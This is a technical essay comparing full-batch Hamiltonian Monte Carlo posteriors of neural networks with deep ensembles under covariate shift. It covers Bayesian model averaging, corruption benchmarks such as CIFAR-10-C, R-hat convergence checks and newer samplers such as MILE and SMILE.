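# Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posteriors and deep ensembles under covariate shift

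## Background: averaging over networks and testing on shifted inputs

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fitted value for each. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from that distribution. A deep ensemble also averages several networks, but it gets them by ordinary training from different random starts. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) compared the two, sampling the BNN's weights with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which is unusually accurate but takes a great deal of computation. The BNN performed better than the deep ensemble on ordinary test images and worse on corrupted ones.

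Both kinds of averaging respond to the same fact: many different weight settings fit the same training data. Take a model with one adjustable weight $c$,

$$f(x) = x + c\,x(x-1),$$

and two training points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every value of $c$ fits both points exactly, since the second term vanishes at 0 and at 1. Halfway between the points, at $x = 0.5$, the curves with $c = -1, 0, 1$ give 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which is not much of a quarrel. At $x = 3$ they give −3, 3 and 9. The training points offer no ground for choosing among them.

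Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, note that practitioners often fit neural networks with millions of parameters to thousands of data points. They also cite earlier work that found large connected regions of weight space in which every network fits the training data well, but their predictions for new inputs differ.

### The posterior and the Bayesian model average

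The Bayesian treatment keeps all the weight settings and gives each a share in the prediction. It begins with a prior $p(w)$, the distribution over weights $w$ assumed before seeing any training data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}|w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, that is, the product of $p(y_i|x_i,w)$ over all training examples. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data come in:

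$$p(w|\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}|w)\,p(w).$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ is then the Bayesian model average (BMA), in which every network contributes its predicted probabilities in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

Nothing here is controversial as mathematics; the formula follows from the sum and product rules of probability. The trouble is that nobody can solve the integral for a neural network, where $w$ may have millions of components. The usual way out is Monte Carlo: draw $M$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior and average their outputs,

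$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{p(y|x,w_1) + p(y|x,w_2) + \dots + p(y|x,w_M)}{M}.$$

All samples count equally in this sum because more probable weight settings are already drawn more often. The sum averages the networks' predicted probabilities, not their weights. If one sampled network gives "frog" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.15, the average is 0.55, so disagreement between networks lowers the confidence of the prediction. This is the method's main attraction for unfamiliar inputs, where one would expect the networks to disagree more.

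### The single best network

Ordinary training produces one network. In Bayesian terms it looks for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the weight setting with the highest posterior density:

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \left[\log p(\mathcal{D}|w) + \log p(w)\right].$$

Suppose the prior is Gaussian, with each weight independent, centred on zero and of variance $\alpha^2$. Then $\log p(w)$ equals $-\lVert w\rVert^2/(2\alpha^2)$ plus a constant, and finding the MAP solution means minimizing

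$$L(w) + \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad L(w) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i|x_i,w).$$

The first term is the standard cross-entropy loss for classification, summed over the training set. The second is a penalty on large weights. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on this sum is

$$w \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\right) w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

so each step first shrinks all the weights by a fixed fraction and then moves them to fit the data. That shrinkage is weight decay, which practitioners routinely use without any Bayesian motive. A narrow prior means strong decay and a wide prior means weak decay. Training only approximates the MAP solution, as gradient descent may settle in a local optimum.

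In the toy model, with a Gaussian prior on $c$ centred on zero, the MAP solution is $c = 0$. It predicts 3 at $x = 3$ and gives no sign that predictions of −3 and 9 were equally consistent with the data.

Wilson and Izmailov describe MAP training as a crude Bayesian approximation that replaces the whole posterior with a point mass at $w_{\text{MAP}}$. The approximation loses little where the posterior is narrow, or where all the networks under it predict much the same thing. Otherwise the MAP and BMA predictions can differ, because the MAP solution depends on where the posterior density is highest, while the BMA depends on where most of the probability mass lies. A weight setting at a sharp peak with very little volume around it can contribute very little to the average. Wilson and Izmailov argue that wide, flat regions of good fit dominate the BMA and that the networks in them generalize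 well. Good generalization is plausible for test data that resemble the training data, but extending the claim to shifted data requires further justification.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the deep ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian neural networks that needs less computation. The method separately trains $M$ networks of the same architecture (5 by default), each from its own random starting weights and with the training examples in its own random order, then averages their predicted probabilities with equal weight. The original version also has an optional step of training on slightly perturbed inputs. Every network gets the full training set. Bagging, an older method, instead trains each network on a random resample that contains only about 63%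 of the distinct examples, and it made results worse in the paper's experiments.

This has the same form as the Monte Carlo sum above, but the members of a deep ensemble are approximate MAP solutions, not samples from the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also saw a difference in principle. Bayesian averaging assumes that one weight setting is correct and considers several only because there is too little data to identify it, whereas combining models can produce a predictor that no single member could match.

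Wilson and Izmailov disagree, arguing first that the difference of principle does not apply to deep ensembles. All members have the same architecture and objective, so as data accumulate and the posterior concentrates on one solution, the ensemble collapses onto that solution too.

Their second point is about how to choose a small number of networks. The aim is to compute the BMA integral, and drawing faithful posterior samples is only one way to do that. Two weight settings that produce nearly the same predictions are redundant in the sum, however probable both may be. Independent training runs tend to end in different basins of attraction, which are separate valleys of the training loss and correspond to separate modes of the posterior. In their account, predictions vary little within a basin and a lot between basins, so five networks from five basins may come closer to the true average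 than a thousand from one.

They tested this on a regression problem with a single input, small enough for 200 HMC chains to give a near-exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than variational inference, which fits a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, to the posterior. Here the fitted distribution covered one basin. Its predictions were far too confident between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it barely helped.

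The evidence, which comes from a very small test problem, supports calling a deep ensemble a BMA only in a rough sense. An ensemble weights every member by $1/M$, regardless of the posterior mass of its basin, and it places each member near the peak of a mode, whereas a posterior sample can lie away from the peak.

### Covariate shift and the test sets

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and test while the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. The training data follow $p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y|x)$ and the test data follow $p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y|x)$. For example, a photograph of a frog taken through fog is still labeled "frog". In the experiments discussed here, the methods have no access to the shifted inputs before the test.

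Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a corrupted edition of its test set, CIFAR-10-C, along with the better-known ImageNet-C. They defined 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise)
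- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Each corruption type comes at five intensities. There is also one spare type per group, meant for tuning. Later papers have included some of these, which is why papers on CIFAR-10-C report 16 or 18 types. At the highest intensities, an image can be so damaged that it hardly determines its class, so assuming an unchanged $p(y|x)$ is a slight idealization there.

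*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 corruptions, chosen from a pool of 31, to the MNIST test set of handwritten digits. Each corruption is applied at one severity that lowers networks' accuracy but leaves the digit legible to a person. A plain convolutional network scored 99.22% on clean digits and about 90.7% on average over the 15 corruptions. (The published mean of 91.21% counts the clean digits as a sixteenth set.) Shifting the digit sideways or vertically lowered accuracy to 56.33%. Fog and added brightness lowered it much less, to 91.68% and 97.32%.

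Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, added two tests on undamaged images from a different source than the training data. In the first, networks trained on MNIST classify digits in photographs from Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which the researchers cropped and converted to grey. In the second, networks trained on CIFAR-10 classify photographs from STL-10, another ten-class dataset. The two datasets share nine classes (CIFAR-10 has frogs where STL-10 has monkeys), and the test uses only those nine.

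Three measures recur in the results. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the most probable predicted class is the right one. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the right class; higher is better, and a confident mistake costs a great deal, since a probability of 0.5 on the right class scores −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

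$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|.$$

A lower ECE is better, but a low ECE alone does not show that a classifier is useful. A classifier that ignores the image and always reports how common each class is would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell images of different classes apart.

### What researchers expected before 2021

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) set the reference point for uncertainty under shift with a large benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. For images, they trained residual networks and tested them on 16 corruption types at five intensities. The table gives their median results over the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling uses held-out data to adjust a trained network's confidence. Dropout here means switching off random units at prediction time and averaging over repeated passes,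 which can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. The last-layer versions apply the Bayesian approximation only to the final layer.

| Method | Log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | −1.120 | 0.127 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | −0.871 | 0.049 |
| Dropout | −0.771 | 0.034 |
| Variational inference | −0.823 | 0.064 |
| Dropout, last layer only | −1.086 | 0.136 |
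| Variational inference, last layer only | −1.158 | 0.135 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | −0.653 | 0.037 |

Ensembles also had the highest accuracy under shift. Model size does not seem to explain their lead, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium and heavy corruption. The approximate Bayesian methods had more mixed results than later summaries tend to suggest. Dropout and variational inference clearly beat a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10, while the last-layer versions did not. On ImageNet, dropout had a worse median log-likelihood than the single network (−3.046 against −2.912). Ovadia and colleagues also found it hard to get variational inference working on ImageNet.

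*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) took this as support for the Bayesian approach, arguing that ensembles won because they reach several basins and so approximate the BMA better than the methods labelled Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov's results with MultiSWAG also supported this view. MultiSWAG fits a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. It covers more of the posterior than the ensemble alone, and it had a significantly better log-likelihood on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

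In 2020, it was reasonable to expect that if performance under shift improved with better approximations to the posterior, samples from a distribution close to the true posterior would do better still. But Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, at least, had already remarked in passing that even an exact BMA does not guarantee robustness when the test domain changes.

The weak point was the premise about approximation quality. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues knew of no work that had measured how closely any of these methods matched the true posterior on networks and datasets of practical size. The approximations scored well under shift, but a good benchmark score doesn't show that a method has found the posterior.

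## How full-batch HMC samples a network's posterior, and whether it converged

HMC is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. MCMC methods produce a chain of weight settings, computing each one from the last by a partly random rule. The rule must make the chain visit every region of weight space, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest methods propose a small random step, then accept or reject it. This is very slow with many thousands of weights, because almost every random direction makes the network fit worse, so only tiny steps have a reasonable chance of being accepted. HMC uses the gradient to move much farther in one step and still reach plausible weights.

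### One iteration

The method treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle, with the negative log posterior as its potential energy:

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D}|w) - \log p(w).$$

With a Gaussian prior this is, up to a constant, the quantity that ordinary training with weight decay minimizes. Training moves the particle towards the bottom of a valley. HMC instead gives it a random push, simulates a frictionless slide for a fixed time, and records where it ends up. The push is a momentum $m$ with one component per weight, and the total energy is

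$$H(w,m) = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2.$$

An iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a fresh momentum $m$ from a standard Gaussian and note the energy $H_{\text{old}}$.
2. Simulate the slide with a long series of "leapfrog" steps of size $\Delta$. Each step updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half:
$$m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, m, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$
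3. Compute the new energy $H_{\text{new}}$ and accept the new weights with probability
$$\min\bigl(1,\ \exp(H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}})\bigr).$$
If the proposal fails, the chain stays where it was, and the old weights count once more in the average.

A frictionless slide conserves energy, so a perfect simulation would always pass the test in the third step. Leapfrog steps have a finite size, so the energy drifts a little. An energy increase of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of acceptance, and an increase of 3 gives 5%. This accept-or-reject test, the Metropolis–Hastings correction, removes the error that the finite steps would otherwise leave in the long-run distribution. It uses only ratios of posterior densities, so the normalizing constant $p(\mathcal{D})$, which nobody can compute for a neural network, cancels out (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*,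 2025).

The pseudocode by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues has a different acceptance formula. They define $f(w)$ as the log of the posterior density but then take the ratio $f(w')/f(w)$, as if $f$ were the density itself. They also apply the factor ½ to only one of the two momentum terms. Used literally, the formula would reject practically every proposal, since with $d$ weights the misplaced ½ alone contributes a factor of roughly $\exp(-d/2)$. The acceptance rates in the paper are far too high for that, so the errors are almost certainly in the write-up and not in the code.

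### Why every step uses the whole training set

Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, perhaps 80 images at a time, and the noise in that estimate does little harm. The noise is much more harmful in HMC because each noisy gradient adds a small random error to the momentum, and the simulated system has no friction to remove the extra energy. Over tens of thousands of steps, the particle would move into regions where the network fits the data too badly. The acceptance test also requires $H$, which includes a sum over all the training data, so a batch is not enough to compute it.

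SG-MCMC methods such as SGLD and SGHMC use small batches and produce somewhat biased samples. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the bias to skipping the accept-or-reject test and to batch noise, which changes the distribution the chain converges to. They expect both errors to spread the samples too widely, especially at larger step sizes.

The size of the bias depends on the shape of the noise. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, ran several samplers on artificial distributions with known moments. They measured the squared error in the average of $\theta^2$, relative to the variance of $\theta^2$. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian much wider in some directions than in others, a full-batch sampler had an error of 0.0001. SGLD's error was 0.033 when the gradient noise was equally strong in all directions, 0.184 when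 it was uneven, and 0.328 when it also changed from place to place. Batch noise in real networks is often highly uneven. The test was harsh, with noise larger on average than the gradient, and ten dimensions is very few. Still, the results are a reason to check a small-batch sampler before using it as a stand-in for the posterior.

### How long to simulate

The length of the slide, $\tau$, determines how different the new weights are from the old ones. If it is too short, the chain shuffles about near its starting point. Izmailov and colleagues set it to

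$$\tau = \frac{\pi\,\alpha}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. The formula comes from a case that one can solve exactly. Suppose the target is just a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$ for every weight. Then $U(w) = \lVert w\rVert^2/(2\alpha^2)$, the force on each weight is $-w/\alpha^2$, and each weight swings like a mass on a spring:

$$w(t) = w(0)\cos\frac{t}{\alpha} + \alpha\, m(0)\sin\frac{t}{\alpha}.$$

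A full oscillation takes time $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of it, at $t = \pi\alpha/2$, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so $w = \alpha\, m(0)$. Because $m(0)$ was a fresh standard Gaussian draw, the new $w$ is an exact sample from the target and is independent of the old position $w(0)$. A longer trajectory is not always better in this example, since half an oscillation leads to $-w(0)$ and a full one returns to $w(0)$.

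The posterior of a trained network is not this Gaussian. The argument for still using the formula is that in a large network the prior sets the scale of the posterior for most weights. The samples of Izmailov and colleagues support this, since the posterior standard deviations estimated from them are close to the prior's for most weights. Where the data constrain a weight to a width $s$ much smaller than $\alpha$, the swing takes only $2\pi s$ and the particle goes back and forth many times during one slide. The method takes so much computation because the steps must be short enough to follow the fastest swings and numerous enough to cover a quarter of the slowest.

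For CIFAR-10 the prior variance was 1/5, so $\alpha \approx 0.447$ and $\tau \approx 0.7025$. With a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps. Each step requires only one new gradient over the whole training set, because it reuses the gradient from the end of the previous step.

To test whether larger steps could reduce computation, Izmailov and colleagues ran 50 iterations at each of four step sizes. They accepted every proposal but recorded the probability that it would otherwise have been accepted.

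| Step size | Average acceptance probability | Log-likelihood of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
| 0.0001 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| 0.0005 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

Increasing the step size tenfold barely hurts predictions, but larger increases make them collapse. Among trajectory lengths from a quarter of the recommended value to one and a half times that value, longer trajectories gave better accuracy and log-likelihood. Earlier attempts at full-batch HMC on neural networks generally used no more than 100 leapfrog steps per sample and mostly involved smaller networks and datasets.

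### The 2021 run and what it cost

The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. Izmailov and colleagues adapted it and its training data to make the posterior well defined and easy to simulate:

- They replaced batch normalization with filter response normalization (FRN). Batch normalization makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the likelihood no longer splits into one factor per example.
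- They used Swish activations in place of the usual ReLU, which has a kink at zero. A smooth energy surface raised the acceptance rate without hurting overall performance.
- They left out data augmentation, the usual random changes to the training images. It would make the energy itself random, and the result would not be a proper likelihood.
- They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images, because that number divides evenly among 512 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's accelerator chips. Each chip handled 80 images. The competing methods got the same subset.

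They ran three chains from different random starting weights, discarding the first 50 iterations of each as burn-in and keeping the next 240 samples. They ran the same procedure on IMDB, a collection of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with a network that combines convolutional and recurrent (LSTM) layers.

| | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | 1/5 | 1/40 |
| Gradient steps per sample | 70,248 | 24,836 |
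| Chains and kept samples | 3 × 240 | 3 × 400 |
| Time per sample | about 1 hour | 105 seconds |

At an hour per sample, 290 iterations take about twelve days, with the three chains running side by side.

Compute is easiest to compare in epochs, or passes through the training set. For the CIFAR-10 run, Izmailov and colleagues report $5\cdot10^7$ epochs in a table and "over 60 million" in a footnote. Both figures seem to be right, since the 720 kept samples took 51 million epochs and the 150 burn-in iterations bring the total to 61 million. The deep ensemble in the same comparison had 50 members trained for 500 epochs each, or 25,000 in all. The HMC run therefore took 2,000 to 2,400 times as many epochs as the ensemble, and a single HMC sample took nearly as many as three such ensembles. Izmailov and colleagues wanted HMC as a reference for judging practical methods and did not propose it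 as one. They promised to make the samples public.

### Comparing the chains with R-hat

HMC guarantees correct samples only in the limit of an infinitely long chain. A chain of 240 samples could have stayed in one small region of the posterior. The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether their results agree.

R-hat puts a number on this. Pick any single quantity, such as one weight or the probability that the network assigns to "frog" for one particular image. Let $W$ be its variance within a chain, averaged over the chains, and let $V$ be the variance of the chains' means. For three long chains, the version that Izmailov and colleagues used comes to roughly

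$$\hat{R} \approx 1 + \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{V}{W}.$$

If all the chains sample the same distribution, their means nearly coincide and R-hat is close to 1. If each is stuck in its own region, $V$ is large compared with $W$ and R-hat grows.

For the predicted probabilities on the test sets, about 91% of the R-hat values on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB fell below 1.1, a common threshold. The results for the weights were worse. Most weights showed no sign of poor mixing, but some had very large R-hat values. In an earlier draft by Izmailov and colleagues, the histogram of R-hat over the CIFAR-10 weights extends to around 60. At that value, the chains' means are several times further apart than the spread within a single chain. The draft's summary was that HMC mixes well in function space "but not in parameter space". The final version softened this to mixing better in function space than in parameter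 space.

Bad mixing in the weights need not matter for prediction, which depends only on the function a network computes. Reordering a network's hidden units, together with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so two chains may sit in different regions of weight space that contain the same functions. This is a good reason to discount the weight results, but the function-space results have problems too. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for wider use of sampling, call the weight diagnostics uninformative for networks with such symmetries and warn that function-space measures can make chains look misleadingly alike.

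R-hat can pass even when chains disagree about a prediction. Suppose each sampled network confidently classifies an image as either "frog" or "not frog", and the average probability of "frog" is 0.37, 0.50 and 0.63 in the three chains. The first and third chains would classify the image differently. Yet R-hat would be about 1.09, which passes, because the differences between the chains' averages are small compared with the spread within each chain.

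Izmailov and colleagues had further evidence of convergence. When they lengthened the burn-in, the quality of the averaged prediction on CIFAR-10 rose slowly and levelled off at about 50 iterations, while on IMDB it showed no trend. For a fixed amount of computing, two or three chains did only slightly better than one long chain. If each chain were trapped in a small region, one would expect the extra chains to help more. On a regression problem with a single input and 120 training points in three clusters, two chains gave almost identical predictions, even between and beyond the clusters, where there was no training data.

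### The same check on corrupted images

The R-hat values come from ordinary test images, but the paper's notable finding concerns corrupted ones. Convergence on ordinary images does not imply convergence on corrupted images, where the training data constrain the predictions less and the chains have more room to differ.

Izmailov and colleagues directly compared the averaged prediction of one chain with that of the other two combined, though they used the comparison as a yardstick for judging other methods. They measured agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of images on which both predictions rank the same class first. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images.

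| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Total variation | 0.074 | 0.133 |

For one corrupted image in seven, the predicted class therefore depends on the chain. Agreement somewhat exaggerates the problem, because corrupted images produce more near-ties between classes, and a tiny difference can flip a near-tie. Total variation doesn't have this weakness, and it also nearly doubles.

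Some of the difference must be sampling noise, since two finite averages differ even if both chains draw from the same distribution. But noise from independent samples would be too small to explain all of it. If all samples were independent, averages over 240 and 480 of them would show a total variation of about 0.03 on an image that splits the networks evenly between two classes, with every network fully confident. An image that split them evenly over all ten classes would give about 0.095, and that is the most extreme case possible. The measured average over all corrupted images, including those on which the networks agree, is 0.133.

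Two explanations remain. Successive samples within a chain may be so strongly correlated that 240 of them carry only as much information as far fewer independent samples. Noise would produce the 0.133 on the evenly split two-class image if each chain were equivalent to only about 14 independent samples. Or the chains may be exploring different regions, whose networks make similar predictions on ordinary images but different ones on corrupted images. The very large R-hat values for some weights fit the second explanation, but the published figures can't show which is right. Under either explanation, the three chains don't give a reliable estimate of the exact BMA on corrupted images, and the paper's statement that its authors "cannot find evidence of non-mixing" in prediction space is too strong for CIFAR-10-C.

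This matters little for the comparison with deep ensembles, because the chains differ over which corrupted images they classify correctly but hardly over how many. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C have a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, much less than HMC's deficit against the ensemble. HMC still did poorly with all 720 samples pooled. The chains also agree with one another more than any of the methods that need less compute agrees with HMC. Bad luck in a single chain is therefore not a plausible explanation for HMC's poor performance under shift.

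All three chains could have missed a region that holds most of the posterior mass, and comparing them with each other would not reveal this. Izmailov and colleagues concede this possibility, which exists for every MCMC method. It is also unknown whether averaging over a hundred chains, if they do occupy different regions, would do noticeably better on corrupted images than averaging over three. Some of this could be checked without drawing new samples, by using the saved ones to compute R-hat and the correlation between successive predictions on CIFAR-10-C.

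### Newer samplers

Since 2021, some work on sampling has moved towards running more, shorter chains without an accept-or-reject test. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) dropped the test in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* because the typical squared energy error grows in proportion to the number of weights, and the acceptance rate falls exponentially as that error grows. Keeping the same acceptance rate in a larger network therefore requires shorter steps, which slow the chain down. They argue that without the test, a slight reduction in step size is enough to make the remaining error small compared with the other errors.

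MILE first trains a deep ensemble and then starts one chain from each member. The particle moves at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. Each chain takes 60,000 steps with two full-batch gradients per step, or 120,000 gradients in total, compared with about 20 million for one CIFAR-10 chain in the 2021 run. The samples come from the last 10,000 steps. Training the ensemble and sampling typically took about twice as long as training the ensemble alone. However, the networks were small, with at most 106,190 weights. The method also relies on the ensemble to find the different regions of the posterior, while each chain explores the area around its starting point. If the chains do not cross between regions, each region's share in the average depends on how often training ended there. A deep ensemble has the same weakness as an approximation to the BMA.

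MILE still needs the full training set at every step, which Sommer, Diao and colleagues call impractical for large datasets. Their successor, SMILE, uses small batches and gets its randomness from the batch noise. It rescales the gradients so that the noise is about equally strong in every direction, and discards any step with an unusually large energy error. The best version reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an 11.2-million-weight ResNet-18, against 90.0% for a deep ensemble, and it also ran on an image transformer with 22 million weights. Given the same number of passes through the data, SMILE closed the gap to full-batch sampling on two of three small regression datasets. On the third, which concerns the energy use of buildings, its log-likelihood was 2.02 against 2.20 for the full-batch method, well outside the reported spread, so their claim that it closes the gap entirely does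 not hold there. They acknowledge that SMILE, like small-batch samplers in general, retains some bias.

Building on these results, Sommer and Rügamer claim in a May 2026 position paper that sampling from a good starting point now takes roughly as long as the training that precedes it. In one small regression example, it took 35 separately trained networks to match a single chain, and training them took longer than sampling. The recent work they survey includes a 73-million-weight image network and a language model in which 218 million of the 8 billion weights were sampled. They say that nobody can guarantee convergence in networks of this size with a realistic amount of compute, and that the goal is a much better approximation rather than asymptotic perfection.

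This is a sensible aim for people who want good predictions, but the 2021 run was meant to show what the posterior itself predicts, whether or not the predictions are good. A sampler that starts from trained networks and stays near them may do better under shift because it covers less of the posterior. Exact-style HMC is still used on much smaller problems. One example in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) has 141 weights and 20 training points, and the method saves computation by running HMC on only the 79 weights that most affect the prediction. None of these newer papers reports repeating the full-batch run at its 2021 scale, so they don't independently check its three CIFAR-10 chains.

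## How varied the sampled networks are compared with ensemble members

Averaging networks helps only if their predictions differ. HMC samples probably differ more in their predictions than the members of a deep ensemble do, but the evidence is fairly indirect. A more direct test would compare how often two HMC samples disagree about a test image with how often two ensemble members do, using the same architecture and training data for both methods. No published work appears to report this comparison.

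### Variety in weights and variety in predictions

A common measure of how far apart two weight settings lie is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_1,w_2) = \frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between two networks' weight vectors equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It is a poor guide to how differently the networks behave, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector but not its predictions. With 100,000 weights, even two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.003 in magnitude. The benefit of averaging networks depends on how much their predictions vary.

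The simplest measure of how much networks vary is pairwise disagreement, the share of test images on which two networks rank different classes first. Networks that make more mistakes have more room to disagree, so researchers usually divide the disagreement by the error rate. Suppose two networks each misclassify 10 images out of 100. If they make the same mistake on 6 images, they disagree on 8, and the ratio is 0.8. If they share only 2 mistakes, they disagree on 16, and the ratio is 1.6, out of a maximum of 2.

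Predictive entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

For ten classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all are equally likely. The entropy of an average is easy to misread as a measure of variety. Two networks that are certain of different classes average to 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. Two networks that are both undecided between those classes give exactly the same average. To tell these cases apart, one can split the entropy of the average $\bar p$ over $M$ networks into two parts:

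$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m\,\Vert\,\bar p).$$

The first part is the uncertainty within the individual networks' predictions. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of the networks' predictions from their mean, where KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69 in the first example and 0 in the second.

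The last section compared HMC chains using agreement and total variation. Both metrics compare two averaged predictions, so they measure how close two methods' predictions are, but not how varied the networks within each method are.

### Separate training runs against samples around one solution

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, wanted to know why ensembles did better than approximate Bayesian methods, especially under shift. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet. They compared networks from separate training runs with networks that they sampled around a single trained solution. They had four ways of sampling:

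- moving away from the solution in random directions
- applying dropout
- drawing each weight from its own Gaussian, fitted to the last part of the training run
- drawing all the weights from a joint Gaussian that keeps the main correlations between them

Networks from separate runs had nearly orthogonal weight vectors and disagreed about many images. Samples around one solution made much the same predictions as that solution, even when their weights were fairly far from it. This held for all three architectures, and the difference between the two groups was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

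Fort and colleagues also calculated how much disagreement to expect from a local sampler. Suppose a trained network has 90% accuracy on ten classes and a second network has 85%. If the second is the first with some of its answers randomly changed, their formula gives a disagreement of 5.6%. If the two make unrelated mistakes, it gives 23.3%. A network made by randomly changing answers can only disagree more by becoming less accurate, and the local samples roughly followed this pattern. Separately trained networks disagreed more at the same accuracy, but less than they would if their mistakes were unrelated, so they share some of their mistakes.

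The difference is larger on unfamiliar images. On the SVHN house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for the joint Gaussian and 0.034 for the separate Gaussians. Separate runs were also the most varied on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Most of the variety comes from the random starting weights, and a smaller share comes from the random order of the training examples.

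Fort and colleagues concluded that ensembles do better under shift because of this variety. This plausibly explains why ensembles beat the four local methods. But if the HMC samples are even more varied, as the evidence below suggests, then more variety does not always mean better predictions on shifted data.

The experiments did not include full-batch HMC. The closest method they tested was cyclical SG-MCMC, which repeatedly raises its step size to leave one region and then lowers it to settle in another. With a ResNet-18, three cycles of 50 epochs produced networks that varied less than separately trained ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This result may not hold for HMC, because a single sample in the 2021 HMC run took about 70,000 epochs.

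### What one HMC chain covers

Unlike the local methods, an HMC chain can move far from its starting point. Izmailov and colleagues computed the posterior density across the plane in weight space that passes through three samples from one chain. The samples lie in areas of high density with lower density between them, so the chain seems to have visited several modes.

However, a two-dimensional slice is weak evidence that the modes are separate. A straight cut across a horseshoe goes through it twice, and the two pieces look unconnected. The two areas here must be connected, because the chain got from one to the other by simulated motion. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the posterior has connected regions containing networks with quite different predictions, and that HMC can move through them.

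This fits an observation by Fort and colleagues, who built curved paths of low training loss between separately trained networks and found that predictions changed along a path while accuracy stayed nearly constant. It fits less well with the view that predictions vary little within a basin and a lot between basins. The separate basins that ordinary training finds may be parts of one larger region. But the slices through one chain contain no ensemble members, so they can't show which method produces more varied networks.

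For some test images, some HMC samples give a class a probability of nearly 0 and others nearly 1, so the samples confidently disagree rather than all being uncertain. But these images are selected examples, and some images would presumably split the members of a deep ensemble in the same way.

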